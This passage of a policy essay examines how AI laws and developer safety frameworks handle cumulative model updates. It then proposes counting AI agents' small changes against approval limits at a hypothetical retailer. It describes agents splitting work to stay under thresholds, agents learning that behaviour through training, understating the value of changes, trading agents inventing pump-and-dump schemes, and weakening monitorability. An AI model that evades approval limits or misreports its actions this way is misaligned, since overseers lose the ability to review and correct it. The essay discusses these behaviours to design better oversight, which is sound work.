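A different approach would be to measure what the model does. A report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre discusses comparing a modified model's capabilities or individual answers with those of the original, as part of deciding whether it has become a new model. This would be a baseline test. If the baseline stayed fixed, the number of rounds of changes or companies involved would not matter. Testing would cost more than counting operations, and someone would have to choose the questions. But it could detect a small amount of training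 with a large effect, such as training that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and some provisions follow a year later, according to the National Law Review. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its training into rounds.

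Most of the duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law also defines a frontier developer by the amount of computing it has itself used or intends to use, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model is not covered merely because the original developer used so much.

SB 53 is much less exact about when a frontier model needs a new report. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but the law sets no numerical threshold for substantial modification. Large developers must instead explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. FDA's rule for ordinary devices also leaves the first judgment to the manufacturer, but FDA advises comparing the product with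 the last version reviewed. SB 53 includes no such advice, so a developer could measure each update against the previous one and never publish another report on that model.

Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Because this deadline does not depend on the size of any update, the summaries can cover changes that the other rule misses, but they do not cover the risks of public use.

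Another California law, summarized in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data before releasing a system or a "substantial modification" of one. Here too, whether a change counts as substantial depends on which versions the developer compares.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It also covered models distilled from them for more than $5 million, which would have closed part of the gap that the EU rules leave for distillation. Amendments in 2026 replaced that definition with one close to California's, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10²⁶ threshold. Both states therefore add up training to decide whether a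 model is covered, but neither adds up later changes to decide when it needs another report.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

Because these laws leave so much to developers, the companies' own frameworks matter a great deal. These published policies describe which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what precautions it will take. Several early ones had explicit rules for adding up successive changes to a model.

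Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in training methods, so a more efficient method counts as extra compute. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

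A rule that measures from the last model tested counts small gains cumulatively. If each update multiplies effective compute by 1.5, three updates multiply it by about 3.4 and a fourth brings the total to about 5.1, past Anthropic's old limit of four. The time limit covered improvements that nobody could express as compute. It was crude but did not require anyone to decide whether an update was significant.

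Anthropic has since abandoned both triggers. Version 3 of its policy, published in February 2026, provides for reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a model between reports that it considers significantly more capable than those in the last report, it explains how the model affects the analysis. Because the comparison is with the last report, small gains can add up to a significant one, and the next report should cover whatever the company missed. But a series of updates could go up to six months without a full public analysis, and Anthropic itself decides what is significant.

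OpenAI's framework changed in a similar way. Its 2023 version called for testing whenever effective compute more than doubled, but the April 2025 version dropped that figure. The newer version covered new frontier models, major changes in how people could use an existing one, and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. An update with a modest, expected gain did not clearly require a new assessment, and the framework set no cumulative threshold that would eventually require one.

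The companies had a reason to give up fixed multiples, since a model can become more dangerous with little extra compute, and a large amount of compute may add nothing that matters for safety. Capability tests measure the danger more directly. But employees and outsiders could check the figure in the old rules, while a judgment that an update is insignificant is hard to challenge without access to the model.

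The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, generally requires signatories to send the Commission a new report on their most capable models at least every six months. A company can skip the report if the model has not changed, but not merely because each change was small.

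## Applying the tests to changes made by AI systems

The rules on model updates count changes that developers make to an AI system, but a system can also change a great deal around it without being updated. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can edit software, move money between budgets, correct records, grant access to systems and rewrite internal rules. A company can require human approval for changes above a certain size, but an agent could stay below that threshold, as people do with legal ones, by splitting a large change into smaller ones.

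Suppose a retailer lets agents make changes worth up to $1 million each without approval. Over 90 days, 30 instances, or separately running copies of AI models, each make two changes worth $0.4 million apiece. The changes total $24 million, but no instance accounts for more than $0.8 million and nobody has approved any of them.

Fifteen of the changes, worth $6 million, depend on a new payment platform. Forty, worth $16 million, serve the single goal of shortening delivery times, which the chief executive assigned. Some changes may belong to both groups.

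### Why small changes matter

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over society through "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts", without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also, less visibly, because these institutions need people. About 60% of US economic output pays for labor, and states depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

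If AI systems take over that work, companies and governments have less reason to look after people. Each replacement may make sense to the firm that makes it, and a firm that refuses may lose out to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can continue even if every AI system follows its instructions correctly.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) offers a mechanism-based critique of this scenario and of a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. But whoever is right about society as a whole, the retailer has a smaller version of the problem, because it has made $24 million of changes that nobody considered together.

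Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the scale of unsupervised AI spending and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason people have to get around it.

Those proposals do not include adding up small changes until the total triggers a review. That idea and everything that follows about how the retailer should count are inferences from the law on splitting.

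### Why volume strains review

The practical reason to reconsider the unit of review is how much work agents can do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. At the peak, about 64 instances of Claude worked at once, and in 11 days they produced 6,778 commits (recorded batches of edits).

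The busiest hour had 695 commits, so a person reading them as they arrived would have had about five seconds for each. Reviewing all 6,778 commits for one minute each would have taken 113 hours, or about ten hours a day over the 11 days.

Two further instances of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to find reasons why it was wrong. They saw only the edit, not the reasoning behind it. Sumner did not try to read all the code, but read a lot of it and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. The new version also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on some platforms.

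By July the team had fixed all 19 faults it knew the translation had introduced. Users may find more, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. Even so, this is a good result for a project that Sumner estimates would have taken three engineers about a year.

One of the 19 faults shows what a reviewer can miss by looking at only one step. The translated code contained a temporary value, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the right one. The temporary value stayed in the code and cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. The edit was reasonable as one step in a series, but nobody made sure the series was finished.

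The project also had two advantages that the retailer lacks. The old program was a fixed baseline, and the tests could compare the new version's behavior with it at any time. The commits also accumulated on a separate copy of the code and affected no users until Sumner merged them into the main version, so a single decision covered thousands of small steps. The retailer's agents change real contracts and budgets one at a time, and the retailer has no test that would show whether the business still works as it should.

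### What each test catches

The table applies the five tests to the retailer's 60 changes.

| Test | Changes that count together | Value | Changes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the present rule) | None | $0.4 million at a time | 60 |
| Dependence | Those that rely on the payment platform | $6 million | 45 |
| Plan | Those that serve the delivery goal | $16 million | 20 |
| Purpose | None, without evidence that someone divided the work to avoid approval | $0 | 60 |
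| Automatic aggregation by instance | Two at a time | $0.8 million | 60, because no total exceeds $1 million |
| Automatic aggregation across the company | All | $24 million | None |
| Total change from a baseline | All, if none of them cancel out | $24 million | None |

The dependence test is easier to apply to software than to roads or coal mines, because programs usually record which other programs they use. A reviewer could list everything that would stop working if the payment platform failed. That is a good reason to review the 15 changes together, even if each is a sensible use of the platform.

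But almost every change in a modern company also relies on the same login system and the same network. A literal dependence test would therefore join all 60 changes, just as it would join a village bypass to the national road network. The company would have to use a test closer to independent utility. It should count together the changes that make sense only on the new platform, but need not include those worth making on any payment platform.

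The plan test is also easier to apply here. Tax courts have to reconstruct a plan afterward, but an agent usually starts from a written instruction. If the chief executive's request to shorten delivery times is recorded in the system, nobody has to infer it.

This test is difficult to apply because someone can write the instruction at any level of detail. If the assigned goal is "increase profits", it covers all 60 changes and everything else the company does. The Environmental Protection Agency gave up the idea of a plant's "overall basic purpose" for the same reason. If a coordinating agent breaks the delivery goal into 40 separate tasks, each instance's instructions describe a small, complete job, and the plan appears only in the coordinator's records. A company that wants to use this test must therefore record which larger task each smaller one came from.

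Even together, the dependence and plan tests miss some changes. If all 15 platform changes also serve the delivery goal, the tests cover 40 changes worth $16 million. If the groups do not overlap, they cover 55 changes worth $22 million. At least five changes, worth $2 million, therefore belong to neither group, and these may be changes that nobody has thought about.

### Staying under a limit without meaning to

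The purpose test is the hardest to apply to AI systems. Suppose a developer trains an agent by rewarding it for finishing tasks on time. Tasks with changes below the $1 million approval limit finish on time in 90% of cases, but tasks with larger changes do so in only 60%, because approval takes several days. The training will then favor smaller changes. The agent may learn to divide work into pieces below the limit even though nobody told it to and it has nothing like an intention to avoid approval.

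The same thing can happen without training. If managers prefer whichever agent interrupts them least, the company will gradually adopt agents that keep changes small. The managers may believe they are simply choosing efficient software.

There is some evidence that training can produce conduct that would look deliberate in a person. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites research by David Byrd in which AI agents trained to trade stocks developed "pump-and-dump" strategies (driving up a price before selling) that no human had asked for. That research concerns market manipulation, so it is not direct evidence about approval limits.

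Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and an investigator might be able to find the purpose there. But several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability.

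Agents are easier to investigate than people in one respect, though, because the retailer can rerun them. It could give them the same tasks in a test copy of its systems with the limit removed, whereas the FTC cannot rerun a merger negotiation to apply its "but for" test. If the average change rises from $0.4 million to $1.2 million, the limit is influencing how the agents divide their work. If the average stays at $0.4 million, the size probably has another cause, such as the usual size of a supplier contract.

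The experiment is not conclusive, since agents may behave differently in a test. It measures the limit's effect rather than anyone's purpose, but the retailer may not need to show purpose. The tax rule on share buybacks already covers a plan whose "purpose or effect" is a series of buybacks, and a company could likewise add changes together whenever its limit has affected their size.

Purpose still matters when judging the people involved. An employee who tells agents to keep every change below $1 million so that the finance department never sees them has done something wrong, and the instruction would be good evidence of it. The company can discipline that employee under a purpose test while using a different test to decide which changes to review.

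### Who counts as one person

Automatic aggregation requires the retailer to decide whose changes to add up. Merger law groups transactions by ultimate parent, but changes made by AI could be grouped in at least four ways. Suppose six employees started five instances each, and 18 of the 30 instances run on one model and 12 on another.

| Who counts as one "person" | Largest total | Above $1 million? | Above $5 million? |
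|---|---|---|---|
| The instance | $0.8 million | No | No |
| The user who started it | $4 million | Yes | No |
| The model, within the retailer | $14.4 million | Yes | Yes |
| The company that deployed the agents | $24 million | Yes | Yes |

Arbel and colleagues examine this problem because courts will need to know who is responsible when an agent causes harm. They imagine a user who asks an agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and launches a group of cheaper agents. One of them connects to a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist when investigators arrive, and it is unclear whether the original and its copies count as one agent or 18.

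Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each AI action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which groups AI systems that share the same stable goals, whatever model they run on. They illustrate thick identity with twins who are both happy if either gets what she wants. Punishing only one twin deters neither, so the law has to treat them as a single agent. They warn that treating a unified agent as several separate ones invites evasion.

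The instance is the worst unit for the retailer to count by. A person who wants a second identity for a bank deposit has to recruit a friend or form a company, but starting another instance takes almost no effort. Arbel and colleagues mention a model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. If each instance had its own allowance of $1 million, the sub-agents on one such task could make $100 million of changes without approval. Each instance's count is also lost when the instance stops running.

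Counting by user is better, but two employees can still split a project between them. Counting by model would not help the retailer understand its own affairs, because the same model might serve a thousand companies. It makes more sense for the model's developer, who might want to know that the model is changing supplier contracts in the same way everywhere, since a single flaw would then affect all those companies at once.

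The deploying company is the best unit for an approval rule because it gives the agents their access and can stop them all. Changes that a contractor's agent makes inside the retailer's systems should therefore count toward the retailer's total, even if another firm owns the agent. In the case of the money-transfer company with two agents, FinCEN similarly looked at what the company as a whole knew.

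Thin identity is enough for this purpose, because the retailer can add up what the instances have done without knowing which of them share a goal. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will also need thick identity so that it can deter the agent itself, since people cannot foresee or monitor everything an agent does. A review, however, stops a change whether or not the agent would respond to a penalty.

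Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", as a way to assign liability. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and the certificates could also support a running total. If one owner could form several A-corps, each with its own allowance, the owner could split actions among them to stay under a threshold. The total would therefore have to cover all of an owner's A-corps, just as merger law counts companies under the same owner together.

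### Responsibility for the whole

A company that adds changes together must also give someone the job of judging the total. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when nobody has that job. The researchers had single agents and teams of agents build the same software, then compared the results. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

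In one task, the software had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. At $4,000 each, that would cost $108,000, or $1,080 per test patient, before counting any costs for the other patients.

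The single agents put more weight on catching cases than the teams did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable.

The agents in the teams mostly did only their own parts. Compared with single agents, they tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on this task. The pattern was similar on a second task, a program that recommends news articles, but it explained the results less clearly.

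The failed remedies are especially relevant to the retailer. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having dedicated reviewers, other programmers or the manager approve each programmer's work. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither these arrangements nor a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any part of it.

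By analogy, the retailer may need to do more than tell whoever checks each $0.4 million change to keep the total in mind. It should make one reviewer responsible for the total and give that reviewer the authority to stop further changes. The reviewer should probably be a person, although the study tested only AI agents in the role.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and the experiment had no approval threshold. Because the two goals conflicted, the teams' software was also cheaper to run, so its lower safety score partly reflected a different trade-off and not just a mistake. The results also seem to conflict with the Bun project, where AI reviewers caught many errors in individual edits. The likely explanation is that many of those errors were visible in the edit itself, while Bun's tests checked the program as a whole.

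### What the reviews would cost

Suppose the retailer adds up all its agents' changes and requires a review before any change that would take the total above $1 million. The total resets to zero after each review. The first two changes bring the total to $0.8 million, and the third would bring it to $1.2 million, so every third change needs a review, for a total of 20 reviews across the 60 changes.

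If the trigger is $5 million, the first 12 changes total $4.8 million and the thirteenth requires a review. There are four reviews in the 90 days, and the remaining eight changes, worth $3.2 million, count toward the next one.

To compare the costs, suppose that a review takes four hours of preparation plus one hour for each change that it covers.

| Rule | Reviews in 90 days | Hours | Most that agents can change before a review |
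|---|---|---|---|
| Review every change | 60 | 300 | Nothing |
| Trigger of $1 million, then reset | 20 | 140 | $0.8 million |
| Trigger of $5 million, then reset | 4 | 68 | $4.8 million |
| One review after 90 days | 1 | 64 | $24 million |

Moving from the $1 million trigger to the $5 million trigger saves 72 hours of review, but it lets the agents do six times as much before anyone checks their work. A single review at the end saves very little by comparison. If an hour of review costs $150, the $1 million trigger costs $21,000 for the quarter, less than 0.1% of the value of the changes. Even that may be wasteful for a company whose agents mostly renew routine contracts, but it is cheap for one whose agents can sign contracts that are hard to cancel.

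Delay may be a bigger burden than the reviewers' time. If the agents stop work for a day at each review, they lose 20 of the 90 days under the lower trigger and four under the higher one. The company could reduce the delay by letting agents continue with changes that do not depend on the one under review, much as FDA lets manufacturers adopt minor changes while another change awaits clearance, but it would then have to accept a larger unreviewed total.

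Because the count resets after each review, each reviewer also needs the second baseline suggested earlier. At the fourth review under the $5 million trigger, the reviewer should see both the latest $5.2 million and the $20.8 million total since the start of the quarter.

Once the automatic count triggers a review, the dependence and plan tests are useful again for organizing it. A reviewer will find it hard to judge a list of 13 changes that look unrelated, just as investigators struggle with cash reports that name hundreds of people. If the list shows which changes use the payment platform and which serve the delivery goal, the reviewer can consider each group together.

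A shared total also has to work when agents act at the same time. If the total is zero and all 30 instances check it in the same second, each will find that its $0.4 million change is allowed and go ahead, so $12 million of changes will take effect before the total is updated. A bank can add up the day's deposits afterward because it only has to file a report. The retailer wants to stop changes before they take effect, so each instance must reserve its amount in the shared total before it acts.

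### Windows and exemptions

The retailer might count only the changes made within a recent period, as many laws do. If the agents spread their 60 changes evenly, they make one every 36 hours. A one-day window, like the one for cash deposits, would never contain more than $0.4 million. The total reaches the $5 million trigger only with the thirteenth change, 18 days after the first, so a 14-day window would never lead to a review either.

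The usual reasons for a look-back window are weaker for AI agents, because old records are cheap to store and counting old changes leaves no private person's affairs unsettled. It would be simpler to count every change since the last review, and to hold a review at least every quarter even if the total is low.

The opposite problem arises when agents work quickly. The Bun project suggests that agents could make 60 changes in a few minutes. The trigger would then require 20 reviews almost at once, and the reviewers would either delay all the changes or approve them without looking. For fast work, the company would do better to follow Sumner's approach and have agents prepare all the changes in a draft that affects nothing until someone approves them all together.

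Exemptions for trivial changes need particular care. Australia's merger rule does not count small earlier purchases, which does limited harm because buying a company takes months. If the retailer ignored changes below $50,000, its agents could make $24 million of changes in 490 steps of about $49,000 each, which would take about 42 minutes at the busiest hourly rate in the Bun project. The retailer can keep most of the exemption's benefit by ignoring changes below $50,000 only until they total $1 million.

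### Changes without a price

Many changes that agents make have no obvious dollar value. Suppose one change lets an agent add new suppliers to the payment system, and three weeks later another lets the same agent approve invoices. Each change costs nothing and may be convenient, but together they allow the agent to pay a supplier that does not exist.

A baseline comparison would reveal a danger that comes from a combination of permissions. Adding up the individual changes would not, because no single change contains the danger. The reviewer could compare the present list of permissions with the list approved at the last review, and ask what each agent can do now that it could not do then. The order of the changes, and who made them, would not matter.

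Changes to records and code may need to be counted separately from money. An agent that corrects 40 customer addresses a day will have altered 3,600 after 90 days. The company could review a sample after every thousand corrections. With separate counts, an agent could stay below the triggers for money, records and code while making substantial changes overall. It seems better to accept that gap than to invent a dollar value for a corrected address.

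Some changes should go to a reviewer whatever their size, just as European law always requires an assessment for certain large projects. Such changes include those to the approval limit, the running total and the agents' own permissions, because each can disable the rule.

People can weaken the rule slowly as well. Suppose managers are pleased with the agents and raise the $1 million limit by 20% each year. After five increases it is about $2.5 million, although nobody proposed more than doubling it. This resembles the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people hand over decisions a little at a time for good local reasons. They admit that many social systems have no external reference point for measuring such a shift. A company has one if it keeps a record of its original limits.

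### Records and completed steps

Every version of the rule depends on a log of changes that were too small to need approval when the agents made them. Such records are expensive for banks, but software can keep them automatically. For each change, the log should include the value, the time, the instance, the user who started it, the assigned task and the larger task it came from, the systems affected, and whether the change can be undone. A reviewer could then apply any of the tests except the purpose test. The agents should not be able to edit the log.

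Even with a perfect log, aggregation usually leads to a review after some of the work is done. Under the $5 million trigger, when a reviewer considers the thirteenth change, the first 12, totaling $4.8 million, are already in effect, and refusing the thirteenth does not reverse them.

The company can restore an earlier version of a program or return unspent money to a budget, but it cannot easily recover a payment to a supplier or withdraw an email. Later changes may also rely on earlier ones. If the reviewer rejects the payment platform after the agents have built 15 changes on it, removing the platform will disable all 15. Before 1976, courts had the same difficulty undoing completed mergers.

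Undoing changes can itself be risky when many agents share the same files. About two minutes into the main stage of translating Bun, one instance ran a command that set aside unfinished work, another ran one that brought it back, and then a third command discarded uncommitted edits. These commands are ordinary for one person working alone, but Sumner had to forbid the instances from using them.

The retailer could therefore use a lower trigger for changes that it cannot reverse. If 20 of the 60 changes are irreversible, a $1 million trigger for those leads to six reviews, and a $5 million trigger for the other 40 leads to three. On the earlier assumptions, the nine reviews take 93 hours, compared with 140 hours under a single $1 million trigger. The agents could never make more than $0.8 million of irreversible changes without a review.

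The company must also choose between a gross and a net count for reversals. A gross count discourages people from correcting mistakes, but a net count would hide the fact that an agent had repeatedly made and undone the same change. A reasonable compromise is to leave a reversal out of the running total if it restores the exact previous state, but keep both the change and the reversal in the log.

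### Would this review too much?

The most obvious objection to a cumulative rule is that it brings back work the company bought agents to avoid. Adding up everything the agents do will also group unrelated changes, such as a warehouse lease and a software license.

This over-aggregation does little harm here, because it only triggers a review, and the reviewer can quickly approve unrelated changes. The simplest alternative, lowering the company's limit for single changes to below $0.4 million, would require 60 reviews instead of 20.

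Advance approval can reduce the burden further. The chief executive could submit a plan for the delivery project to a reviewer before it starts. The plan would cap the project at 40 changes and $16 million, set a closing date and list what the agents may alter. Changes within the plan would not count toward the running total. If that first review takes 44 hours, and the $1 million trigger applies to the other 20 changes, the company needs seven reviews and 86 hours instead of 20 reviews and 140 hours. It can also consider the largest group of changes while it can still choose a different approach.

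As with medical devices, this works only for predictable changes. A vague plan to improve the business would recreate the original problem with a larger limit.

### Can agents or their users get around it?

Splitting stops being useful once the company adds up all the changes. If the agents halve each change to $0.2 million, they make 120 changes, and the total passes $1 million at every sixth change, so there are still 20 reviews. An agent that learned to make small changes because they avoided approval would no longer gain anything by it.

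An agent could still get around the rule by understating a change's value. For example, it might record a three-year contract at its annual cost of $0.4 million, although the contract commits the company to $1.2 million. Sara Lee's undervalued purchase and federal agencies' low cost estimates are human examples of understatement. The retailer should take values from signed contracts and payment records where it can, not from the agent that proposes the change.

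A user could also move part of the work to employees or to an outside firm whose agents do not count. A comparison with the baseline would detect that, because it covers every change to the company's budgets and contracts, whoever made it. This is a reason to run the comparison from time to time, even if the automatic total is the main trigger.

Once agents or users know the trigger, they may time a doubtful change to fall just after a reset, when the next review is furthest away. Under the $5 million trigger, such a change could be in effect for more than two weeks before anyone saw it. The company could make this harder by choosing each new trigger at random between $3 million and $5 million and keeping it secret. Levmore worries that secret limits make people too cautious, but this matters less here because reaching the trigger leads only to a review.

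Random checks of single changes would also help. If each change has a 10% chance of being reviewed, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of the 15 platform changes is about 79%. This is useful for finding a bad change, but a reviewer who sees one or two of the 15 will not learn that $6 million of changes now depends on the same platform.

The people who run the company are harder to guard against. If reviews delay profitable work, managers may raise the threshold for review, widen the exemptions or appoint a reviewer who approves everything. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to grow as AI systems become more valuable. An internal rule gives little protection against managers who no longer want it, so a company's board or an outside regulator would have to approve any change that weakens it.
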